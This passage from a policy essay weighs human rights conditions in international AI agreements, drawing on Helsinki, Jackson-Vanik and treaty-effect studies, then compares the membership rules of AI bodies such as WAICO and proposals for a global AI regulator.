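Three features made the text more useful than its critics expected. It confirmed the right of individuals "to know and act upon" their rights. It required every government to publish the whole text and make it widely known, and Soviet newspapers printed it. It also provided for further meetings, starting in Belgrade in 1977, where governments would review how well each had kept its promises.

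In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group. They collected reports of abuses, checked them where they could, and sent them to the governments that had signed the Helsinki Final Act. In January 1977 more than 200 Czechoslovaks published Charter 77. They pointed out that their government had confirmed the two UN covenants on human rights at Helsinki and had since printed them in the official register of laws. They asked the government to obey them. Similar groups formed in other Soviet republics and in Poland, and an American one later became Human Rights Watch.

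These people suffered greatly. The Soviet authorities arrested Orlov in 1977 and sentenced him the next year to seven years in a labour camp and five of exile. Jan Patočka, a philosopher who spoke for Charter 77, died after long police interrogations. By 1982 so many members of the Moscow group were in prison or abroad that the few who remained dissolved it. So for a decade, a reasonable observer could have judged the human rights provisions a failure.

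Daniel Thomas, a political scientist, argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that they were not. He says the Final Act helped bring down communist rule by giving scattered critics a common language and a foreign audience, and by making it harder for communist governments to improve relations with the West while jailing people who quoted it. The sequence of events supports him, but economic failure and Gorbachev's decision not to use force were at least as important, and we cannot know how the 1980s would have gone without Helsinki. It is well established, however, that dissidents used the text constantly and that Western governments took up their cases at the review meetings.

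An AI agreement could copy the features that made Helsinki useful. A minimum clause for an incident channel might have four parts:

1. An incident means loss of control, a serious accident, a cyber-attack or help with weapons of mass destruction, and excludes speech and peaceful assembly.
2. Neither side will use the channel to request or pass on information that identifies a model's users, except through existing legal procedures with a court's approval.
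3. Nothing in the agreement permits or requires a government to restrict rights that it has already accepted.
4. Both sides will publish the agreement in full and review it every year.

The first two would be worth having even if China ignored the others, because they also bind the democratic side. An American agency could refuse a request without accusing Beijing of anything. The third is more like a reminder. The UN Cybercrime Convention contains a clause like it, which did not satisfy the convention's critics.

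A human rights clause can also do damage. If it lists three protected rights, governments may treat the rest as unimportant. Negotiators may also accept a sovereignty clause in exchange, which could help censors more than the rights clause helps the people they censor. A rights clause is also useful only if somebody can use it. The Soviet Union was a harsh dictatorship in 1976, but Orlov's group could still give documents to foreign journalists in Moscow for months before the first arrests. In China today, the police would probably find such a group sooner, partly by using AI.

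### Making benefits depend on rights

The Jackson-Vanik amendment to the US Trade Act of 1974 tied trade benefits to one human right, the right to emigrate. It denied normal tariff rates and government credit to communist countries that restricted emigration, unless the president granted a waiver each year. Its main target was the Soviet Union, which in 1972 had imposed a heavy tax on educated people who wanted to leave, most of them Jews hoping to go to Israel.

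The threat of the amendment may have worked better than the law itself. Soviet officials stopped collecting the tax in the spring of 1973, while Congress was still debating the amendment, and about 35,000 Jews left that year. Gerald Ford signed the act in January 1975. The Soviet government rejected its terms within days, and only about 13,000 Jews left that year. Congress had capped government-backed credit for the Soviet Union at $300 million, so the reward for complying had shrunk just as the demand became public and humiliating.

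Emigration then rose to about 51,000 in 1979, fell below 1,000 in 1986 and passed 70,000 in 1989, all under the same law. Superpower relations, and later Gorbachev's reforms, explain these swings better than a condition that never changed. Supporters of the amendment can reply that the 1979 peak came when Moscow hoped for both a waiver and an arms treaty, which would mean that the condition helped when a reward seemed within reach.

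The same law required the United States to decide each year whether to renew China's waiver, which it had received since 1980. After the Tiananmen killings, the decision became a yearly argument about human rights, and it helped some individuals. In May 1990, just before George H. W. Bush had to decide, the Chinese government announced the release of 211 people detained after the protests.

In 1993 Bill Clinton ordered that renewal of China's trade status in 1994 would depend on "overall significant progress" in several areas, including political prisoners and the treatment of Tibet. China made little progress, and American companies lobbied hard to keep their access to its market. In May 1994 Clinton acknowledged that China had not met the standard, but he renewed its trade status anyway and stopped tying it to human rights.

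A little algebra shows what went wrong. Let V be the value of the deal to the government that is under pressure, R the cost to it of the reform, and p the chance that the other side will go ahead even without the reform. If it refuses, it can expect pV. If it reforms, it gets V − R. So it reforms only if

p < 1 − R/V

If, to use invented numbers, V is 5 and R is 3, the government will reform only if it thinks there is less than a 0.4 chance that the other side is bluffing. China's leaders could read about the lobbying in American newspapers, so they had good reason to think the chance was much higher. Where a reform threatens the rulers' hold on power, R may exceed V, and then even a fully credible threat will not work.

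China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001 without any conditions on human rights. After 15 years of negotiation, it accepted lower tariffs, changes to many laws and an annual review of its compliance that other members did not face. To prepare for China's entry, Congress had voted in 2000 to make normal trade relations permanent. This ended the yearly vote and, in effect, the use of human rights as a condition for trade. Congress set up a commission to monitor human rights in China instead.

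Clinton had predicted that membership would make China freer, and joked that trying to control the internet was like trying to nail jelly to the wall. Hundreds of millions of Chinese became better off, but the political prediction failed. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, classified China as "not free" in 2001 and still did in 2025. The case shows that China will accept intrusive conditions on the subject of an agreement when it wants the benefit badly enough, although its critics say it has broken many of them. It does not show that conditions on rights would have worked, since nobody imposed any. Much of the leverage over China disappeared on the day it joined, so a body that wanted to keep some would have to hand out its benefits in stages.

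### What the statistical studies found

Case studies like these may be unrepresentative because someone chose them. Several researchers have instead compared many countries over many years.

Oona Hathaway, a legal scholar, published the most discouraging result in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002). She examined genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation in 166 countries over nearly four decades. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better records than those that had not. But when she used regression to control for influences such as wealth, war and democracy, ratification was not associated with better practice, and in some cases was associated with worse. Hathaway suggested that ratification can win a government credit for good intentions and so relieve the pressure on it to change, though she did not conclude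 that treaties cause torture.

Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks objected in *Measuring the Effects of Human Rights Treaties* (2003) that her data could mislead, because a country that becomes more open may report more abuses even while committing fewer. Christopher Fariss later found a related problem in the scores that most of these studies use. The scores come from annual reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International, which have applied stricter standards over the years. A government that behaved as it had in 1980 would therefore get a worse score in 2010. More countries had ratified treaties by 2010, so ratifying them appears to go with worse conduct.

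Fariss built a statistical model that combines those scores with records of particular events, such as mass killings, that depend less on changing standards. In a 2018 article in the *British Journal of Political Science*, he found that ratification is associated with better conduct when the corrected scores are used. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov disputed the correction the same year, arguing that the evidence for a changing standard was weak. Hathaway's negative result is therefore much less secure than it looked in 2002, but a positive association does not establish that the treaties improved conduct.

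In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons tested whether human rights treaties cause governments to improve their conduct. Governments that ratify a treaty may already be planning to improve, so she used factors that influence ratification but should not directly affect conduct, such as a country's legal tradition and how hard its constitution makes it to ratify. She combined this with case studies of Chile, Israel, Japan and Colombia. Treaties helped most in countries that were partly democratic or in transition, where people had both a reason to demand their rights and some chance of success through courts, elections or protest. The treaties often added little in stable democracies, and people in stable autocracies had few ways to use them.

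The evidence for human rights conditions comes mainly from Emilie Hafner-Burton's *Trading Human Rights* (2005). She studied 177 states from 1972 to 2002, measuring repression by government murder, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment. She distinguished trade agreements with "hard" standards, which make benefits depend on respect for rights, from those with "soft" standards, which only declare support for them. Membership in agreements with hard standards was associated with less repression in later years. Soft standards and ordinary human rights treaties showed no consistent benefit.

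Gabriele Spilker and Tobias Böhmelt checked that result in 2013. They suspected that governments sign agreements with hard standards when they expect to meet those standards anyway. So they matched countries that had joined such agreements with similar countries that had not, and the benefit of hard standards largely disappeared. Their study leaves the best evidence for conditions in doubt, but it does not prove that conditions are useless, because matching can only account for differences that researchers have measured.

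### How far this carries over to AI

These studies measure killing, torture, imprisonment and other violations of long-established rights. None covers censorship by chatbots or the use of language models to monitor minorities. A government could improve its score by using AI to deter protest, since it would then need to arrest fewer people. Finding out whether an AI agreement helps or harms rights will require new measures, such as repeated tests of what models refuse to do.

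The bargaining position is different too. Many of the hard standards in Hafner-Burton's study came from the European Union, whose smaller partners needed its market and aid far more than it needed theirs. An American negotiator who asks China to limit the training of dangerous models wants that limit to protect Americans. Threatening to withdraw over human rights would mean threatening to leave Americans in danger, and the Chinese side would know it. In the formula above, p is then close to 1. The worse the shared danger, the less credible the threat, and the less a government can use it to enforce human rights.

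A negotiator can get around this by attaching conditions to something other than safety. The parties would keep the hotline or the training limit whatever happened, but access to American chips or rented computing power would depend on, for example, not using them in surveillance projects. This may not give the negotiator much leverage, though. Bessent reported "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best chip that Nvidia is allowed to sell there, and said the Chinese were trying to build their own. China might want better chips more, but selling them would shrink the lead that a coalition of democracies depends on. The United States can also act without China's agreement. In 2019 it restricted exports to Hikvision, SenseTime and other companies over their part in repression in Xinjiang.

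Simmons's result is a reason to expect a rights clause to have little effect in China and rather more elsewhere. If an American-Chinese agreement became the model for a wider one, its wording would reach countries such as Kenya, which Freedom House rated "partly free" in 2025. Judges and campaigners there can still use a treaty against their own government, so the clause might help someone win a case. That is the best reason to argue over the wording even when the first signatory intends to ignore it.

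A minimum clause makes the most sense for the incident channel. China would give up little by accepting it, and the definition of an incident is useful for safety as well as for rights, because vague alerts would waste recipients' time. If Beijing rejected even that definition, the United States would learn something about how Beijing meant to use the channel. A limit on training could include the same clause, while diplomats raised prisoners and censorship at every meeting under a separate agenda, as Shultz did.

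Human rights conditions belong in agreements that the democratic side can do without. Sales of computing power to the Gulf monarchies suit them better than any safety agreement with China, because the United Arab Emirates wants American chips and could not easily get as many elsewhere. The American government could have required the Emirates to keep its security services off the Abu Dhabi campus and to let outsiders verify this. But the American government also wants the sale, which makes it harder to insist on such conditions.

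## Choosing a membership rule: what existing bodies do

The founders of a standing organisation have to decide who may join, whereas the United States and China could set up an incident channel without deciding who else belonged to it. Governments have already tried several admission rules for AI bodies, and four cover most cases: shared values, geography, technical capability, and openness to any sovereign state.

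### Four rules in use

**Shared values.** The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) began in 2020 with fifteen members, most of them rich democracies, who committed to developing AI in line with human rights and shared democratic values. In 2024 it merged with the OECD's work on AI, which took it to 44 countries. The rule let GPAI start from principles its members already accepted, but it also kept out China and most of Africa and Asia. It was a weak test of conduct, because a commitment on entry is poor evidence of how a government will behave later. Members include Turkey, which Freedom House rated "not free" in 2025, and India, which V-Dem, a Swedish-based project that classifies political systems, called an electoral autocracy in the same year.

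**Geography.** The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a guide to AI governance and ethics in 2024. ASEAN's members now range from Timor-Leste, which Freedom House rated "free" in 2025, to one-party Laos and Vietnam. Because membership is based on region, they didn't have to argue over whose government was good enough, but the guide is voluntary and leaves nearly everything to national governments. The European Union is also regional, and its AI Act is binding law. But the EU admits only democracies and has courts to enforce what they agree, so geography alone explains little about how strong a body's rules will be.

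**Technical capability.** Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its work requires a government office that can test AI models, though Kenya had no institute comparable to the British one when it joined. Because the group is small and technical, its members could run joint tests, including some of how models behave in languages such as Swahili. The drawback is that China is absent, though it has more leading AI labs than any country except the United States. Members can test the Chinese models that anyone may download, but they can't exchange findings with the Chinese officials who oversee the labs.

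**Open membership.** In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All UN member states can take part in the Dialogue, which meets in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's 40 experts assess the risks, opportunities and effects of AI, according to Xinhua. They serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members include two Americans, two Chinese, and Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist whom the Philippine government prosecuted.

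The open membership rule let the UN bodies claim to speak for everyone and put Chinese and American scientists on the same panel. The trade-off was that governments gave the bodies very little power. The panel may not cover military AI or tell governments what to do, and the Dialogue is only for discussion.

None of these four rules is conduct-based, meaning that none makes admission depend on a state's AI rules and its record of keeping them. GPAI comes closest, but its test concerns political values more than what happens in a country's AI labs.

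### A study of fifteen bodies and texts

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares fifteen international AI bodies and texts. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the fifth at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. They finished their draft in June 2026, a month before governments founded WAICO, so they had to judge the organization by Chinese statements about what it would be.

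They recorded how each body admits members and scored its organisational machinery out of five. A body earned a point for having its own budget, and others for permanent staff, rules on voting, a published charter and a clear definition of who belongs. They also read each founding text for its emphasis on certain principles, giving each principle 0, 0.5 or 1. Five of these scores go into an index:

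orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive score means a text leans towards sovereignty and development, and a negative score means it leans towards rights and safety. Breadth of membership runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body that any state may join. The table gives eight of the fifteen results.

| Body or text | Entry rule | Orientation | Breadth | Machinery (0–5) |
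|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as planned | open | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS leaders' statement | club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | open | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | open | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| GPAI | values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
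| EU AI Act | regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Only WAICO and the Chinese government's own 2023 initiative (+1.5) combined fully open membership with a score above UNESCO's. Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing global organisation combined open membership, no values test and a focus on development. They considered the International Telecommunication Union as a counterexample, since any state can join and it works to close the digital divide, but rejected it because it is a technical agency and not a general organisation for AI. That distinction is fair, but it makes the gap they found rather narrow.

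A more serious limitation for anyone weighing safety against rights is that Guey and colleagues put both on the same side of the index's formula. A text that gets full marks for rights and zero for everything else scores −1, as does a text that gets full marks for safety alone. If negotiators dropped every mention of human rights to win a stricter safety rule, the score might not change. The study therefore cannot show whether safety and rights conflict, which is what someone negotiating with China would most want to know.

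The zero point is misleading too. Three principles count in one direction and two in the other, so a text that fully endorsed all five would score +1 and look as though it favoured sovereignty and development. A text that mentioned none of them would score 0, the same as the UN bodies. The entry labels also require judgement. Guey and colleagues call the safety institutes' network values-based, although what its members do together depends mostly on technical skill. They published their scores so that others could contest them, and acknowledge that they did not formally test whether different coders would agree.

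The results on development are easier to accept because they don't depend on the formula. None of the eight Western-led bodies and texts made closing the gap between rich and poor countries a central aim, and six of them scored zero on it. Six of the seven others scored the maximum. This supports a complaint that developing countries have made for years, and helps explain why a Chinese proposal attracted support so quickly.

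### How governments founded WAICO

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed WAICO at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Chinese foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said WAICO would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

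Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Lingua Sinica's *China and 28 Nations Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists them:

- **Asia and the Middle East:** China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Oman
- **Africa:** Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia
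- **Latin America and the Caribbean:** Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela
- **Europe:** Russia, Belarus and Serbia.

Eight more governments signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Xinhua reported that by November a Chinese spokesperson was counting 38 founding members, one more than the July announcements account for.

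In its 2025 ratings, Freedom House classed 18 of WAICO's first 29 signatories as "not free", 7 as "partly free" and 4 as "free" (Brazil, Lesotho, Senegal and South Africa). The eight later signatories bring the totals to 23, 9 and 5, so about three in five are "not free". The ratings are a rough guide because they measure political rights and civil liberties rather than whether voters can remove their rulers, and governments do lose elections in some of the "partly free" countries. WAICO is therefore a mostly authoritarian body with a substantial democratic minority, which includes two of the largest democracies in the developing world.

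António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi Jinping's 2023 initiative and said that every nation needed "a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO is independent of the UN, so his presence did not commit the UN to anything. But it was very valuable to Beijing, which presents WAICO as supporting the UN rather than competing with it.

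Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. The Russian government published its acceptance on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Chinese officials still describe WAICO as an organisation in preparation.

### What is known about the agreement

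The signed text does not appear to be public. The Chinese legislature's decision, as Beijing Daily carried it, is a single sentence with no agreement attached. Kazakhstan's AI ministry posted a draft and took public comments until 15 July, the day before the signing, according to Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*, which left no time for comments to change the text. UN members have to register their treaties with the UN, which publishes them, so the text should become public at some point after it takes effect.

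Until then, outsiders have to rely on official descriptions, which are much fuller on purpose than on power.

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent intergovernmental organisation whose purpose is to promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists more practical tasks: harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. The Kazakh draft limits cooperation to civilian uses.

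**Admission and voting.** The state broadcaster CCTV reported that the agreement has provisions on membership, organisational structure and decision-making, but did not describe them. Ma's remark in 2025 suggests there is no political test for joining, but it does not settle whether existing members can turn an applicant down, or whether China has more votes than smaller members such as Lesotho.

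**Duties.** CCTV reported that WAICO membership will not affect a country's cooperation with others or bring "unnecessary" restrictions on its AI development. On this description, WAICO is a forum for exchange and development aid that places few burdens on its members. This should discourage a government that wanted WAICO to limit dangerous models.

None of these accounts mentions human rights. The closest thing is the commitment to the purposes of the UN Charter, which include promoting respect for human rights. A member could cite that commitment, though the Chinese government usually cites the Charter to defend sovereignty. The phrase "people-centered", which Lingua Sinica traces to Xi's 2023 initiative, does not commit anyone to a particular right.

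Guey and colleagues made three predictions to test their account of WAICO. They expected its members to be mainly developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, and no major Western economy has joined. They expected little overlap with GPAI, and only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both. They also expected WAICO to impose no political condition on entry. That fits what officials have said, but nobody can confirm it without the text.

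### Why governments joined, and what critics fear

Developing countries had said what they wanted before WAICO existed. When the General Assembly created its two AI bodies in 2025, Iraq's representative spoke for the G77 and China, a large group of developing states, and asked for fair access to AI, a full part in shaping the rules, and respect for sovereignty, fairness and transparency.

WAICO offers some of this as material help. Xi announced training and seminars for developing countries, regional cooperation centres and an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI, and RCC welcomed it as a step towards "balanced rules" that serve countries still building their digital capacity. Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs called AI "the next chapter" in his country's cooperation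 with China. Most of these remarks reached the public through Chinese state media, and Lingua Sinica notes that Xinhua published the Indonesian minister's remarks without independent comment on the terms. They are still plausible reasons to join, and a government with few chips and no AI company of its own gives up little by signing.

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, set out the case against WAICO in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). He argues that Beijing's idea of multilateralism rests on "cyber sovereignty", under which each state controls its own internet, largely free of international human rights law. In his view, WAICO can do harm without replacing other forums, by bringing governments together, training officials and setting technical standards until Chinese practice comes to look like ordinary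 good practice. Its members can then argue for that practice in more influential bodies.

Training is the part of this argument to take most seriously, because officials who learn one way of regulating chatbots will probably use it. The claim should also be testable, since it would be supported if Kenyan or Zambian regulators trained in Shanghai went on to propose security reviews of political content at home. Caster has no such evidence yet because WAICO has barely started, and he himself calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful".

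Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), doubts that WAICO is mainly about norms. In the same collection, she describes it as a container for projects that China already runs with individual countries. She thinks norms might still spread, but more through Chinese models and infrastructure than through documents. She adds that if WAICO led to stricter testing of Chinese models, some of which have weaker safeguards than Western ones, people well outside its membership would be safer.

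The critics and the new members are partly concerned with different questions. Caster is asking how WAICO will affect freedom of speech, while the governments that signed were asking who would give them access to AI. People in Lusaka or Jakarta have an interest in both, and no membership rule forces a choice between them. An open organisation could train officials and also publish its rules on content, but WAICO's founders have not shown that they intend to do so.

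### Authoritarian partners in Western-led groups

Western governments also work with authoritarian states on AI when they need something from those states. The clearest case is Pax Silica, a group that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and data centres for AI. Early participants included Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the group's declaration in January 2026, and India signed in February.

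Freedom House rated both Gulf monarchies "not free" in 2025. Voters cannot remove the national government in either country, and both have imprisoned people for what they said online. They brought Pax Silica money, cheap energy and sites for data centres. Pax Silica asks its members to be reliable supply-chain partners and has no human rights test. In practice its membership rule is capability-based, but Washington must also trust the applicant.

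Pax Silica differs from WAICO in that most of its members are democracies, where journalists and courts can challenge what their governments agree to. As a supply-chain group, it also doesn't claim to write AI rules for the world, so its members confer less legitimacy on one another as regulators. But it can pass on technology that makes repression easier, and in that respect it deserves at least as much scrutiny as WAICO's seminars. An American official who said that China could not join an AI body because of how it treats its critics would have to explain why the Emirates could join Pax Silica. The official could honestly answer that the United States is competing with China and not with the Emirates, but that is an argument about security rather than rights.

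Some governments have joined both sides. Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's minister for AI, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership* reports that he also signed an American-backed joint statement in Washington, and describes shared support for light regulation, start-ups and research. Freedom House rates Kazakhstan "not free", but neither Beijing nor Washington seems to have objected. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of AI safety institutes. Describing governments as split into two blocs therefore overstates how far most of them have committed to either side.

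### The choices for a democracy

A democracy outside WAICO can join it, observe it, compete with it or oppose it.

**Joining** gives a government a say while the organisation's practices are still taking shape. The nearest precedent is the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a Chinese-led development bank that Britain, France and Germany joined as founders against American advice. The bank adopted environmental and social standards much like those of older lenders, and supporters of joining partly credit the European members. In 2023, however, its Canadian head of communications, Bob Pickard, resigned and accused Communist Party members of dominating it. The bank denied this, and Canada froze its involvement. The Europeans could read the bank's charter before they joined, whereas a government joining WAICO today would have to ask Beijing for a copy of the rules and could not easily debate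 them in public.

**Observing** is a smaller commitment than joining. Several countries and international organisations sent representatives to the signing without becoming members, so a government can probably attend some meetings as a non-member. It would learn what officials are being taught and which standards are in preparation. It would also lend WAICO a little prestige, about as much as China gained from the first day at Bletchley. The agreement has not been published, so it is unclear whether it provides for formal observers.

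**Competing** means offering developing countries something better. The development scores in the study by Guey and colleagues suggest that Western-led bodies have hardly tried this. They could pay for computing time, train regulators and help build models in languages such as Luganda, with rules against using the models to monitor critics. WAICO lets its members work with others, so countries could accept this help without leaving it. The weak point is reliability. Blablová notes that abrupt changes in American policy on access to advanced models have made China look like the steadier supplier.

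Opposing WAICO outright would mean pressing other governments to stay away. Washington tried this with the infrastructure bank and failed, and it would be harder with WAICO now that 38 countries have signed. Opposition could make sense in a few places. Caster is alarmed that Serbia signed, and Serbia, like Georgia, is a candidate for EU membership. The EU can fairly require candidates to adopt its AI Act and put that law ahead of any conflicting WAICO standard. It has offered Lesotho nothing comparable to membership, so the same demand would sound absurd there.

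For now, most rich democracies should observe and compete, and make publication of the agreement their first condition for doing anything more. The democracies already in the agreement are best placed to ask for publication. Brazil and South Africa could release the text when they send it to their legislatures for approval, and lawmakers there could ask how members vote, who pays and whether anything in it limits what their citizens may say.

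## Comparing proposals for a global AI regulator

As of late 2026, no global AI body can stop a company from training a dangerous model. Researchers and campaigners have proposed many that could, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, cites at least ten. The proposals are mostly meant to prevent accidents and misuse, and the best-known ones contain little about authoritarian governments. Five questions help show how such a government would fare under each proposal: what the regulator would control, who could join, what a non-democratic member would get and have to do, what would happen to non-members, and whether the proposal mentions human rights.

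### What the regulator would control

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four possible institutions. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the technology's risks and benefits, much as the UN's climate panel assesses climate science.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help governments to apply them and perhaps check that they did.
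- A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop advanced AI and spread access to countries that companies neglect.
- An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together with large amounts of computing power, as CERN does for particle physics.

Only the governance organisation would be a regulator. Ho and colleagues leave open how far it should check compliance, and warn that adequate monitoring would be very hard between rival powers.

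In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) describe such a regulator in detail. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries whose AI laws meet a common standard, and other countries would restrict trade with those that fail to meet it. Companies would keep building frontier models under national supervision.

The next proposal would end commercial development of such models. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that a single international laboratory be the only place allowed to train the most advanced AI. Member governments would order cloud-computing companies to refuse training runs above a set size, and would check on one another. The laboratory would have no internet connection, and its scientists would work in separate compartments under strict background checks. It would first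 try to build models no more capable than existing ones but provably safe, and would pause if it could not.

Andrea Miotti's campaign group, ControlAI, later published *A Narrow Path* (2024). The plan's first phase consists of national laws and institutions meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, international institutions would keep rivalry between states from causing those controls to collapse.

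MIRI's proposal would also halt frontier development. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) and ban large training runs everywhere. It includes no equivalent of MAGIC's exclusive laboratory, although the agency's council could authorise exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

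Three of these proposals set a threshold of 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs while training a model, but they use it for different purposes. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring developers to have a licence to exceed it. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest it as the limit for everyone except MAGIC, and the If Anyone Builds It draft suggests it as the limit for everyone. GPT-4, released in March 2023, probably took about twenty times as many operations. The licensing proposal would therefore have put the leading companies under supervision, while the other two would have stopped their main line of work.

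The draft's limit on hardware follows from its limit on training. Governments would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into a declared, monitored site. The draft counts one H100 as 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 16 of them would need

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 63 million seconds

or about two years to reach the limit, even if they ran perfectly. A data centre with 50,000 of these chips could do it in under six hours. Small groups of chips are therefore fairly safe to leave alone, as long as nobody secretly connects them.

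### Certification, step by step

Certification deserves the closest look because it is based on a country's AI rules, regardless of its form of government. Trager and colleagues borrow the idea from aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering regulation. Their proposal has four steps.

1. The IAIO writes a minimum standard together with national regulators. For frontier AI, the standard might require every country to license large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
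2. Each country puts the standard into law, and the IAIO audits the country. Auditors ask whether the law matches the standard and whether the national regulator can enforce it. They don't normally inspect companies, so trade secrets stay at home. A government without enough experts can ask the IAIO to monitor its companies for it.
3. A country that passes receives a certificate covering its whole jurisdiction. It has to keep meeting the standard to stay certified.
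4. Certified countries refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones, and refuse to sell them advanced chips. The IAIO could require these bans as a condition of certification. A government that wanted to spare a friendly country would then have to change its own law and risk its own certificate.

Aviation shows that authoritarian states can take part in such a system and even help to enforce it. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits each country's safety oversight. The United States can bar airlines from a country that falls short, and Chinese law accepts foreign flight-crew licences only if they meet the organisation's minimum standards. Both rules apply regardless of how the other country chooses its leaders.

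The results of these systems are encouraging but hard to interpret. Trager and colleagues report that accidents in civil aviation fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers rose several thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of this decline. The share of countries complying with the anti-money-laundering standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but Trager and colleagues admit that nobody knows how far money laundering itself has fallen.

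Certification also has an advantage in trade law. World Trade Organization rules allow restrictions that protect life or security but forbid arbitrary discrimination between countries. A ban based on a published safety standard would be easier to defend than one aimed at dictatorships.

The main weakness of certification is that it gives little leverage over large economies. In recent years the FATF's blacklist has contained only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, none of which most countries depend on for trade. Companies now use AI to design, make or sell many products, so refusing Chinese goods "whose supply chains embody AI" could mean refusing a large part of China's exports. Beijing might reasonably doubt that anyone would do this, just as it doubted Clinton's threat over its trade status in 1994. Trager and colleagues concede that the departure of one key state could set off a chain of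 others. Certification would therefore work best on middle-sized countries that import their chips, and would work on China only if China had helped to write the standard and wanted it to succeed.

Governments can also use international standards as an excuse to restrict rights, as happened with the FATF. The FATF asks governments to stop terrorists from raising money through charities. In December 2020 Turkey passed a law that let the interior ministry suspend charity officials on trial for terrorism offences, and presented it as a step towards meeting FATF standards. Turkish prosecutors have used such charges against journalists and human rights lawyers. The FATF had not asked for this, and it later revised its guidance to protect legitimate charities. An AI standard requiring governments to prevent "misuse" could give them a similar excuse. The IAIO could reduce this danger by stating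 what the standard does not require, such as restrictions on lawful speech, and by having auditors report national rules that go beyond it.

### Who may join

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, gives the clearest reason to treat authoritarian states differently. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he argues that they are more likely to make unsafe decisions about powerful AI, partly because dictators face few checks and become too sure of their own view of the world. He compares them to a machine-learning system that adopts a single explanation of its data, and democracies to one that weighs every plausible explanation. His other reason is that authoritarian governments put keeping power ahead of everyone's safety. He offers no data for either claim, though China's early suppression of warnings about Covid-19 fits both.

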